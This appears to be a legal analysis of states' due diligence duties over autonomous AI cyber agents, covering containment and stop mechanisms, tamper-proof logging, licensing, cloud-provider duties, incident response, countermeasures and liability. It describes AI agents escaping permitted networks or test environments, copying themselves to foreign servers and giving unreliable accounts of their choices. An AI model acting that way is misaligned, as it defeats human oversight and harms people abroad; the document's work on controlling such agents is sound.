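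Containing an agent that leaves its permitted network requires both noticing the escape and stopping the agent. Suppose an agent escapes in 1 of every 100 runs, staff notice 90% of escapes, and the stop mechanism works 90% of the time. Together, these safeguards contain 81% of escapes, leaving about 1.9 uncontained escapes per 1,000 runs. Raising detection to 99% without improving the stop mechanism would only reduce that to about 1.1. Expensive monitoring is therefore a poor investment if the agency never tests the stop mechanism.

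The test should be realistic, with the agent in the middle of a task and the usual staff on duty. It should also cover what happens after the agent is halted. Halting an agent halfway through a change to a water company's controls could leave the pumps in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it, so the agency needs a plan for restoring them. Copies of the agent on other machines have to stop too.

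### Records that nobody can alter

Records can limit the effects of an accident and prevent a second one, although they do not prevent the first. If an agent has broken into eleven foreign companies and its operators know of only three, they can use a full log of its actions to find the other eight. Just Security calls for such logs to be detailed, timely and tamper-proof.

The usual method is to send each log entry immediately to a separate computer that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Each entry can also contain a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that missing or altered entries can be detected. Neither the agent nor the team whose conduct may be questioned should have access to that computer.

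No rule of customary law specifically requires logs of this kind, but a state has good reasons to keep them. Under *Corfu Channel*, it cannot simply claim it did not know. A 2001 draft of the ILC's commentary went further and placed more of the burden of proof on the state of origin than on the complaining state. A government accused of carelessness with its own agent will have nearly all the evidence, and if it has kept no log, a court may well infer that it was careless.

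Logs can miss actions that nobody thought to record, and they can grow so large that nobody reads them. They are also better at showing what an agent did than why. An agent's written explanation of its choices may be wrong, so investigators should give more weight to the commands it sent. Secrecy is likely to be the most common problem, because a military agency will not want to hand its logs to a foreign government. An independent inspector with a security clearance could examine the logs and confirm the main facts.

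The remaining guardrails in Just Security's proposal deal with accountability. Companies would face stronger penalties for negligence or breach of contract. The programme's coordinators would report to Congress any AI operation that exceeded its limits, with as much public disclosure as possible.

### What military policies cover

Published policies could fill some of the gaps in the law, but those on autonomous weapons have mostly avoided software. Liivoja and Väljataga, citing the 2017 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons systems, write that its drafters deliberately left out cyber capabilities because time was short and the subject was already complicated enough. Governments in international talks on autonomous weapons agreed to consider protecting such weapons against hackers, but they also avoided the idea that a weapon might consist entirely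 of code.

General policies on AI are much less specific. According to Coco and Dias, the US Defense Department's 2020 principles require its use of AI to be "responsible" and "governable", including through appropriate human control. The French defence ministry has made sufficient human control a guiding principle. Canada recommended in 2018 that officials decide case by case how much autonomy a system should have. Australia has come closest to a concrete commitment on software by accepting that the duty to review new weapons covers some cyber capabilities.

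The Canadian approach best fits the variety of cyber tools, but it gives outsiders the least to check. An injured state could hardly prove that an official had breached a policy of deciding each case on its merits. The French and American wording has a similar weakness, because neither government specifies in those principles how quickly a person must be able to stop a system or who must approve it.

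Governments also face pressure to take risks with military AI. In a 2021 report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged Washington to publish a policy on the use of AI in cyber operations, but it also called for "relentless experimentation" with military AI and a system that rewards risk. Coco and Dias note that twelve of the commission's fifteen members were current or former senior executives of large technology companies, and argue from this that the experts who review military AI should be impartial. Impartiality seems even more important when the reviewers work for the agency that wants to use the system.

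## What must a state require of companies and other private operators?

Most AI agents belong to companies. A state is not generally responsible for what an independent company's agent does abroad, but it may be responsible for failing to regulate the company. Suppose a firm rents a hacking agent to anyone who pays, and a customer uses it to shut down a foreign port. The port's government can argue that the state failed to regulate the firm, either because no law required the firm to check its customers or because the state never enforced the law it had.

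According to the June 2001 United Nations draft of the commentary on the Articles on Prevention, a state has to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but does not have to involve itself in a private operator's working decisions. Ordinary officials and courts then handle individual cases. The operator pays for the precautions and the state pays for the inspectors. A government with a sensible law and competent inspectors has therefore probably met its duty to regulate, even if one company deceives them.

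### The minimum for every state

Costa Rica has given one of the clearest official accounts of the minimum required of states. It says they must put in place "certain basic protective measures" in line with their capabilities, such as a law against cybercrime, a computer emergency response team and a national point of contact. Costa Rica derives these measures from the Corfu Channel rule, but thinks a state breaches that rule only if harm follows. On this view, a country without a cybercrime law would not be in breach until that gap led to harm.

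Without a law against hacking, the police may have no power to seize a server or help a foreign investigation. An emergency response team can identify infected machines and tell their owners what to do. With a contact point, a foreign government does not have to send an urgent warning to a ministry's general inbox outside office hours. Even a state with no AI industry needs the law, the team and the contact point, because anyone there can rent a server or download an agent.

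Criminal law and policing are less suited to accidents than to crimes. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the main treaty on the subject, requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access only when it is intentional. If a company's autonomous agent breaks into a foreign clinic's computer systems while carrying out an innocent task, its operators may have committed no crime, and the police may have no grounds to intervene.

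A state where companies develop or run highly capable agents therefore needs other rules as well, such as compulsory testing, incident reports and a power to order a company to switch an agent off. Few countries have leading AI developers, so most do not need a specialised regulator for them.

### Does international law already require states to regulate AI?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control and destroy humanity, but Druzin and colleagues think the possibility is enough to trigger the duty. They regard the principle as part of general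 international law and argue that it requires governments to act, while others read it as only permitting action.

They also rely on the right to life. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but a state must protect people against threats from others. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. For dangerous activities, that court expects states to regulate licensing, operation, security and supervision. Relying on human rights law also has a practical advantage, because existing courts and committees can hear complaints, whereas it might be hard to find an international court with jurisdiction over a claim based on precaution alone.

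This argument depends on the precautionary principle having a firmer legal status than it does. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel, in a dispute over biotech products, found no authoritative decision recognising the principle as general or customary law. Some scholars say it applies only to the environment. International courts have treated precaution as part of due diligence, but those cases concerned the sea and the seabed.

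The right-to-life cases also differ from the threat of extinction by AI in that officials could visit the waste site and the reservoir and see who lived nearby. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint against Australia about sea levels rising over the next ten to fifteen years to show that a threat need not be imminent. But the Human Rights Committee found no breach of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

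Victims abroad face a further obstacle, because a human rights court may find that they are outside the state's jurisdiction. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights refused for this reason to let six young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries. A patient whose hospital was disabled by a foreign company's autonomous agent might be refused on the same ground. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, however, accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for environmental damage to people outside its territory.

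Even if all these steps hold, the conclusion is only that governments must do something. A state could require licences, make developers pay for damage, demand incident reports or stop certain research, and a general duty to protect life does not determine which. Human rights courts leave states some freedom to choose, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work.

Most specifically, they suggest that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harm. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, and they concede that such a shift has too little international support so far. The ICJ also declined to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*. Taken literally, the suggestion would keep every large AI model off the market, since nobody fully understands any of them.

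A more modest version of the argument is convincing. A government that hosts leading AI developers should at least ask what harm their systems could cause abroad. How much more it must do depends on the evidence for each danger. The evidence that agents can break into networks is stronger than the evidence that AI will cause extinction, so a duty to guard against break-ins hardly needs the precautionary principle. The right to life supports only part of this duty, because it covers an agent that could disable a hospital but not one that steals engine designs.

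The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, writes in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to people and companies abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. The "arguably" is warranted for malfunctions because the no-harm rule's application to software is disputed.

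The Partnership recommends testing before and after deployment, limits on what an agent can do, human oversight of high-stakes decisions and remedies for those affected. It addresses this advice to both governments and companies, and does not present each item as a legal requirement.

### Could a state license AI as it licenses factories?

Article 6 of the 2001 Articles offers a more concrete model, because it requires a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance. To apply this model to AI, a state would first decide which activities need permission. The United Nations commentary suggests identifying hazardous industries by features such as their energy source, their distance from a border or their use of listed substances. For AI, a regulator could look at the computing power used to train a model, its results on hacking tests and the tools it can use.

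The developer would then submit a risk assessment, and the regulator could attach conditions to its permission, such as keeping the model off the internet during tests. Article 6 also covers planned changes that would make a harmless activity hazardous. For example, a company might need permission to turn a program that corrects spelling in computer code into one that searches other people's networks for flaws.

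The final text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), also requires a state to review authorisations it has already issued for existing activities. The commentary gives operators a reasonable time to comply and lets the state decide whether they may keep operating in the meantime. A state would find it hard to justify allowing another year of operation for an agent that can attack hospitals.

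Any AI licence is hard to time because developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, whereas engineers can estimate a factory's emissions from its plans. A licence that applies only when the product goes on sale would also come too late for laboratory accidents, such as OpenAI's models escaping from a test environment in 2026. A regulator would probably have to give permission in stages: before an especially large training run, before tests with a route to the internet, and before release. Each stage adds delay, and a regulator without its own experts would depend on what the developer told it.

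Licensing is harder still for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Users can then run copies on their own machines and remove the safeguards through further training. Ending an authorisation under Article 6 can stop a factory's emissions, but it does not remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

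The state therefore has its best chance to act before the developer publishes an open model. It could require the developer to test a version without safeguards, since a criminal would use that version. The risk of criminal use is a reason to take extra care with models that could cause grave harm, but not to ban every open model. Hospitals and security researchers use open models too, and withholding one prevents little harm if an equally capable model is already available elsewhere.

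It is unclear whether the developer's state would be responsible if somebody used a downloaded copy in an attack. The Corfu Channel rule fits poorly, because the attacker may no longer be using that state's territory. The no-harm rule could cover the state's decision to permit publication, if the state could have foreseen significant harm. But the state could reply that the harm resulted from a third party's deliberate choice, which the 2001 Articles were not designed to cover.

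### When developer, server and user are in different countries

Suppose a company in one country develops an agent and offers it through servers in a second country. A customer in a third country uses it to attack a hospital in a fourth. The first three states each control something different:

| State | What it can control | What it cannot easily control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's state | Testing, release, and access to models that the developer hosts | Copies that people have already downloaded |
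| Server's state | The machines, their internet connections and the hosting company's records | The model's design, or copies running in other countries |
| User's state | The person or company giving the instructions | Models and servers abroad, without help from other states |

Article 6 applies to activities in a state's territory "or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control", so more than one state may owe a duty at once. None can excuse itself just by pointing to the others. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ reasoned that several states acting together might prevent a harm that none could prevent alone. The same reasoning suits this example, where the attack continues if everyone involved waits for the others. The developer can close the customer's account, the server's state can preserve the logs and the user's state can send the police.

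The developer's state may have more control than the table indicates. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe an American export-control order that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The order effectively disabled the models for every customer. A state that can do this for its own security cannot easily claim that it has no power over a hosted model that is harming another country. But such an order also cuts off hospitals and security teams that use the model for defence.

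### Regulating the companies that supply computing power

A state can also require hosting and cloud companies to help. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on AI operations that fall short of force, proposes matching a provider's duties to the probability and severity of harm, what the provider knows, how much of the infrastructure it controls, what it can reasonably do and how much leverage it has over the customer. Providers might have to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases. They would owe these duties under national law. The paper does not claim that international law imposes a general duty of due diligence on the companies themselves.

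Providers vary greatly in what they know and control. A company that rents out an empty server may know the customer's name and the volume of traffic, but nothing about the software. A company that hosts the AI model may be able to see the agent's instructions and stop a single account. A state can reasonably expect more of the second company. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that attackers may also need payment services and outside tools, so governments could cut off an operation at several points, if they have the legal authority.

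This approach works better for detecting the training of large models than for stopping individual attacks. A cloud provider can easily notice a customer who rents 10,000 advanced chips for three months, but an agent running on one rented server for an afternoon looks much like ordinary use. A person who runs an open-weight model at home needs no cloud provider. Strict identity checks in one country may also drive criminals to providers in another.

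A requirement to inspect everything customers do would come close to the general monitoring that governments have said due diligence does not require. A requirement to report only defined warning signs, such as repeated complaints about the same account, is easier to defend. The provider would also need a way to restore service quickly, since a false alarm could disconnect an innocent business.

### How far do existing AI laws go?

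The European Union has the most developed rules of this kind. Its AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations fall into this category. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. They must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows an open-source exception for some documentation duties, but none for the systemic-risk duties.

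The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The EU's new enforcement team has 38 members (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

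These powers could matter when an AI agent is harming people. The Commission can require a provider to take a model off the market (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a regulator has to find out about the harm first. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* states that the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* justifies this partly on the ground that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. A European government can therefore comply with the Act while its military contractor runs a hacking agent with no safeguards. International law, including the duty of due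 diligence, then determines whether that government has taken reasonable care.

California has chosen a lighter approach. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

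California's law defines a critical incident largely in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer might not have to report an agent that copied files from a foreign company without disrupting its systems. The law also does not require California to pass reports on to the injured state, which may need them most.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. But they apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. A company that sold an agent only to foreign customers could therefore fall outside them, although China's criminal and cybersecurity laws might still apply.

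These laws are evidence of what reasonable care can include. If companies in Europe can already test models and report incidents, a rich state with a similar industry cannot easily call such measures impractical. Compliance with a national law is weaker evidence that a state has protected people abroad, because the law may have a different purpose. Article 55, for instance, concerns systemic risks "at Union level", a phrase that does not clearly cover a risk that falls entirely on Kenya or Peru.

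Governments did not adopt any of these laws to meet an international duty of due diligence. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the act's aim is "to foster trustworthy AI in Europe". National laws can count as state practice, but laws adopted for domestic reasons do not show *opinio juris*. It would be better evidence of custom if a government answered a foreign complaint by saying that its AI law fulfilled an international duty.

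Governments still seem to regard international AI rules largely as something to negotiate. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The United States opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. A customary duty to regulate AI developers would be difficult to establish while the United States, which has authority over several of the leading ones, takes that position.

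## What must a state do once harm has begun, and what does it owe afterwards?

Even a well-regulated company can lose control of an AI agent. Suppose that at 8:00 one morning an agent on a rented server in country A starts deleting patient records at clinics in country B. At 9:00 B's emergency response team sends A the server's address and a description of the damage. A now knows about the harm, so it has to respond with reasonable care.

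### Stopping the agent and warning others

Switzerland has published one of the more specific official accounts of what A must do. In its view, a state that is or should be aware of an incident violating another state's rights must take all reasonable measures to stop it or reduce the risk. The state must also "close any loopholes immediately" and help to intercept and trace the incident. In the example, A's officials would tell the hosting company to disconnect the server, then find out who rented it and how the agent got into the clinics. In their 2021 explanation of norm 13(c), UN experts called for much the same steps, but the norm is voluntary. They added that a state without the necessary skills can ask other states or private companies for help.

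Disconnecting one server doesn't protect victims whom the agent can still reach from elsewhere, so A may also have to warn them. *Corfu Channel* is good authority for this, because Albania's breach was a failure to warn. Article 17 of the 2001 Articles on Prevention requires the state of origin to notify states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and to give them all the relevant information it has. According to the International Law Commission, "without delay" means immediately on learning of the emergency. Giving notice does not affect later claims about liability.

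The commentary refers to a convention on nuclear accidents, which says a warning should include the time, place and nature of the accident, its cause and likely development, and the protective measures the state has taken or planned. An equivalent warning about an escaped agent would include the model it runs on, the passwords it holds, the machines it has reached, what it will probably try next and how to block it.

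A government laboratory may not want to reveal so much. Article 14 lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or would expose industrial secrets, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. The commentary applies this exception to advance notification, later information exchanges and information for the public. It does not mention emergency warnings, which suggests that secrecy is a poor reason for delaying one. A could keep the agent's design secret and still tell B how to recognise it.

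Kreuzer found that the duty to warn is less firmly established in cyberspace than the duty to stop a known operation. Article 17 does not bind states by itself.

### Keeping the evidence

Officials who rush to stop an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did. Switching off the server erases its working memory, which may contain the agent's instructions. It is usually better to cut the network connection, then copy the machine's contents before shutting it down.

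No customary rule specifically requires this. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime comes closest. Its members keep contact points open around the clock, and a member preparing a formal request can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days. But the convention is for criminal investigations, so it may not help B if the agent caused the damage by accident and nobody committed a crime.

A also has to investigate, because it can't tell B that the danger is over until it knows how the incident began. Article 12 of the 2001 Articles requires both states to share information that could help prevent further harm, so B should tell A what its clinics have found. The exchange continues after the activity ends if something dangerous remains, such as nuclear waste, the example the International Law Commission gave. An agent might leave behind stolen passwords or a dormant copy of itself on a foreign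 machine.

### Seconds and diplomatic notes

These duties depend on governments having time to write to each other. A diplomatic note usually goes from one foreign ministry to another through an embassy, and then on to an authority that can act. If this takes nine hours, which would be quick, and the agent needs four minutes to delete everything it can reach, A will have nothing left to stop when the note arrives.

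With autonomous cyber systems, a government has to do much of the work before an emergency. Article 16 requires the state of origin to prepare contingency plans, which should include early warning systems. The commentary notes that an emergency can be sudden without being wholly unexpected, and calls for national points of contact with the latest means of communication. In May 2024 the United Nations opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents, so one country's technical staff can now reach another's without going through an embassy.

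Even a telephone call takes minutes, so A could save time by letting a duty officer order a disconnection without asking a minister, or by requiring hosting companies to isolate a server automatically when it shows agreed warning signs. But a false warning could disconnect an innocent hospital from the internet. If a warning is urgent and unchecked, A should use a form of isolation that it can reverse within minutes.

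Speed also affects what B can complain about. If the harm was over before any message could have arrived, B can't argue that A reacted slowly. B has to point to an earlier failure by A, such as having no law requiring the operator to test the agent, or a later one, such as not telling B which passwords the agent had stolen.

### Does carelessness break the rule before anyone is hurt?

Suppose that B's warning arrived on Monday, A's officials ignored it, and the agent deleted records from Wednesday to Friday. Under Article 14(3) of the ILC's Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues. A was therefore in breach only from Wednesday to Friday, even though it was already careless on Monday. The ICJ took this approach in the Bosnian genocide case, where it held that a state can breach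 the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

If the clinics had blocked the agent on Wednesday, A would not have breached a duty of this kind. It seems odd that an obligation of conduct should depend on luck, and the ICJ has not always required harm. It treated Costa Rica's failure to assess its border road as a breach in itself. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, also points to the ICJ's climate opinion, in which the court stated that causation is necessary for reparation but not for responsibility in the abstract.

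The best way to reconcile these authorities is to ask what the particular rule requires. If it requires a specific step, such as an assessment or a warning, a state breaches it by not taking that step. If it requires a state to prevent an event, the state does not breach it until the event happens.

The difference matters most after a near miss. Without a breach, B cannot take countermeasures to make A improve its safeguards. But under Article 11 of the 2001 Articles, if B has reasonable grounds to fear significant harm, it can send A a documented explanation and ask it to reassess the risk. If A still sees no need to notify B formally, B can insist on consultations. During the consultations, if B asks, A must take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

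### Whose failure was it?

B doesn't have to prove that A was behind the agent. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that attributing a failure to act is easy, because Article 4, the rule on state organs, always applies. A state can also commit an omission by taking an ineffective measure when a better one was reasonably available. For example, A's police might email the hosting company and wait three days for a reply when they had the power to order a disconnection.

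Governments often make a state's responsibility for failing to act sound harder to establish than it is. Schmid and Erceiş examined the statements of 15 states in the UN's 2021 compendium. Nine accept that omissions can make a state responsible and refer to the ILC's Articles, but then write almost entirely about attributing cyber operations. Estonia presents due diligence as particularly relevant when "state responsibility cannot be established". Schmid and Erceiş consider this inaccurate, because a state that fails in its duty of care is responsible for its own failure, though not for the attack. They also object to calling this responsibility "indirect", which may make it sound less serious.

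Some scholars go further and say that omissions need no separate analysis of attribution, since identifying who owed the duty is enough. Besson objects that this confuses whose conduct it was with whether the conduct broke a rule. Schmid and Erceiş keep the two questions apart but agree that the second is much harder. A and B will therefore mainly dispute how much A had to do.

### Causation and proof

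To receive compensation, B must show what would have happened if A had acted properly. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the injury. Suppose the agent damaged four clinics between 8:00 and 10:00 and eight more between 10:00 and 14:00. If A received the warning at 9:00 and could reasonably have disconnected the server by 10:00, its failure to do so caused at most the damage to the last eight clinics.

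The claim for compensation could still fail. If the agent had already copied itself to servers in other countries by 9:30, disconnecting the original might have saved none of the clinics. B might then win only a declaration that A broke the law, as Bosnia did over Srebrenica.

A state can owe full compensation for harm that somebody else started, so A would have a weak defence if it also argued that the agent's operator caused the harm. In December 1949 the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947, the whole amount claimed, although nobody had proved that Albania laid the mines. However, compensation can fall if the victims' own negligence contributed to the loss. For example, a clinic that ignored three warnings to fix the flaw the agent used might recover less.

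B normally has to prove its case. No fixed standard of proof exists, but CCDCOE finds that international courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence" when deciding whether a state has met the conditions for countermeasures. That means showing that a claim is substantially more likely to be true than not.

Most of the evidence B needs is in A. B can show what happened to its clinics, but A's files record when officials opened the warning, what they ordered and how the hosting company replied. *Corfu Channel* allows a court to draw inferences in this situation. In 2022 the ICJ went further in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, requiring Uganda to show that its failure to meet its obligations in the Ituri region had not caused particular injuries there. But Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, so the decision is only a loose analogy for a government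 that failed to control a rented server.

Article 19 of the 2001 Articles offers a way to establish the facts without a court. If two states can't agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can require an impartial fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chair from another country. The states must consider the commission's report in good faith, but they don't have to accept it. Computer logs may be lost within those six months, so B should ask A on the first day to preserve them.

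### Stopping the breach and repairing the damage

A state that has broken the rule must end the breach. If the breach is an omission, the state must take the step it failed to take, such as disconnecting a server that is still carrying out attacks. It may also have to give assurances that the failure will not happen again, perhaps by setting up a monitored contact point.

State A must also make full reparation to State B for the injury it caused. A could hand over copies of the deleted records if its investigators found any on the server. Compensation would cover losses that B can measure in money, such as the cost of rebuilding databases and treating patients elsewhere. It would not cover the affront to B as a state, for which A might owe an acknowledgment or an apology.

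The ILC began debating more detailed rules on compensation in July 2026, based on a report by Mārtiņš Paparinskis. Oyarzábal wants the rules to reflect the kind of obligation a state has broken. He also supports Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against "crippling" compensation. This safeguard could matter a great deal for autonomous software, because if a small state carelessly ignored a warning about a worm, the damage abroad could exceed the state's annual budget.

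### Countermeasures

If A refuses to act, B may be able to take countermeasures, provided that A breached a binding duty. For example, B might break into the server in A and disable the agent, an act that could otherwise violate A's sovereignty. Switzerland does not limit countermeasures to the computer used in the original incident, as long as they aim to make the responsible state comply with the law.

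B has to follow a procedure before taking countermeasures. Costa Rica lists three steps meant to prevent escalation: B must call on A to comply, notify A that it intends to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The Czech Republic and Austria accept that a state may skip the notification in urgent cases. Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States deny any absolute duty to give advance notice of a cyber countermeasure. Governments disagree less about the call to comply, which most lawyers think is necessary even in an emergency.

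They also differ over how sure B must be. Canada's national position, in CCDCOE's collection, says a state needs reasonable grounds for its accusation but does not have to publish the evidence a court would want.

The response must also be temporary, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Proportionality depends on the seriousness of A's breach as well as B's injury, so it limits B more when A was only careless. Ignoring a warning is usually less serious than launching an attack, even when the injury is the same. Disabling one server for a day may be proportionate, but shutting down A's tax office probably isn't, even if the clinics lost a great deal.

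Other states cannot simply take countermeasures on B's behalf. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) argues that a state not injured by the breach may help the injured state take its own countermeasures, if the help is otherwise lawful. In a separate summary, Chatham House notes that state practice and case law have done little to clarify the conditions for countermeasures.

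### Can an autonomous system take the countermeasure?

Human procedures are slow, so a government might want its own software to hit back. Stroppa's study for CCDCOE, *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, concludes that autonomous systems are unlikely to meet the legal conditions for doing so. They would have to make the judgments about blame and proportion that Haataja describes, foresee the effects of a response, and stop once the other state complied.

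Part of this argument depends on the technology of the time. Stroppa doubted that anyone could encode qualitative judgment in a program, but current AI agents can weigh conflicting evidence and explain their conclusions. Even an excellent agent would still face some of the difficulties.

An agent could send a demand for compliance in a fraction of a second, but the demand has little purpose if the countermeasure follows a second later, because the other state needs a real chance to comply.

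A claim based on due diligence also requires facts that network traffic does not contain. B's agent can detect packets arriving from A, but it can't determine whether A's officials have read the warning, what they could reasonably have done, or whether they are already contacting the hosting company. Without those facts, it can't establish that A has breached its duty, so it can't establish that a countermeasure would be lawful.

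B's response also risks harming third states. An attack may pass through a server in country C, whose government has done nothing wrong. If B's agent disables that server, A's earlier breach does not justify B's breach of any duty it owes to C.

The other responses Stroppa considers make different demands on software:

| Response | What B must establish | Role for autonomous software |
|---|---|---|
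| Countermeasure | An earlier breach by the target state, and normally an unanswered demand | Carrying out a decision that officials have already made |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it | Warning officials and preparing options |
| Retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act) | Only that the act is lawful | Acting alone within fixed limits |

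B can plead necessity without showing who was behind the attack or that anyone broke the law. The plea is only for exceptional cases, and B can't use it if it helped to cause the danger or if its response would seriously harm another state's essential interests. France wants officials to decide each case individually. B might also owe compensation for any damage its response causes, and Oyarzábal wants the ILC to clarify this.

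Stroppa finds retorsion the most suitable response for autonomous systems to carry out. These systems could slow down malicious traffic, or use a decoy computer inside B's own network to study the intruder's behaviour. These measures don't need a prior demand because they break no rule.

B may therefore use an autonomous system to carry out a countermeasure, but should not let it decide whether to take one. Officials would decide whether A was in breach, make the demand, wait as long as the danger allows and approve a particular target. The software could then act quickly within those limits and stop as soon as the attack ended.

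### When everyone took care

A owes B nothing under due diligence if A did everything reasonable and the agent still destroyed the records. A has not breached its duty to prevent harm, even though B's patients are no better off than if A had been careless.

Liability without fault would fill this gap because the duty to pay arises from the harm, even without a wrongful act. An earlier United Nations text from the ILC's work likewise separated the subject from state responsibility, describing it as the distribution of losses from activities that are not unlawful. CCDCOE traces liability without fault to *Trail Smelter* and notes that some scholars want to extend it to cyber harm.

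The ILC's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss give the fullest general model. They recommend that states ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims of significant cross-border damage from hazardous activities. The operator should normally pay, even if it was not careless, and should have insurance or another financial guarantee. An industry fund could add to this, and the state should make sure that more money is available if these sources are not enough. In the example, the clinics could claim from the company that ran the agent without proving that the company had made a mistake. A government agency that ran the agent would presumably have to pay as its operator.

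This liability model has clear advantages for AI agents because it puts the cost of harm on whoever chose to run the agent, and nobody has to reconstruct why the agent took a particular step. Article 15 of the 2001 Articles on Prevention would complement it by giving foreign victims the same access to the courts of the state of origin as that state's own people have.

There are also serious objections to the 2006 principles. They are only recommendations, and like the Articles on Prevention they were written for hazardous activities with physical consequences. They don't suit an attack by criminals who hide their identity and have no insurance. Insurers may also be unable to cover software that harms thousands of customers at once, since they rely on most policyholders not claiming at the same time.

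*Trail Smelter* is weaker support for strict state liability than it may appear, because Canada had agreed by treaty to pay $350,000 for the earlier damage before the arbitrators began. When governments have wanted strict liability for states, they have written it into a treaty, and no such treaty covers software. The 1972 Space Liability Convention, for example, makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

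The legal scholar Luke Chircop has proposed using due diligence as a test of attribution. If A failed to take reasonable care against an operation from its territory, the law would treat the operation as A's act. B would no longer have to show that A controlled the attackers. Private hackers usually break no international obligation of their own, but the proposal addresses this problem by treating their act as a state's. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, an analysis of countermeasures against a state that enables attacks, mentions this idea but still treats due diligence as an obligation.

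Chircop's test attributes an operation only to a careless state, so it would not help B if A had taken proper care. It would make a careless state answer for more, which is also its main weakness. A state whose ministry missed an email could become responsible for an attack as if it had ordered it, and if the attack was destructive enough, B might even claim a right to use force in self-defence. The ICJ's effective control test prevents this by separating what a state does from what it fails to stop. States with few cyber specialists would be the most exposed under Chircop's test, although their limited capacity would lower the care expected of them.

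Liability without fault is the better of the two answers to accidents, because victims can receive compensation without accusing a government of an attack it did not carry out.

### Has any state made such a claim?

No state appears to have brought a due diligence claim over a cyber operation before an international court, or to have publicly and formally accused another of breaching a binding duty of this kind. A government could have made such an accusation in a private note, so the public record may be incomplete.

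Several governments have come close to invoking or acting on a legal duty of due diligence. After the cyber attacks of 2007, Estonia asked Russia to help investigate under a treaty on legal assistance, and Russia refused. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this". In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested members of another ransomware group, REvil, acting on information from the United States. Neither government said that a legal duty of due diligence required the arrests.

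In July 2021 the European Union, in language even closer to a claim, urged China not to allow its territory to be used for malicious cyber activities, and to take all appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address them. But it relied on the UN's norms of responsible behaviour, not on customary law, and did not ask for compensation.

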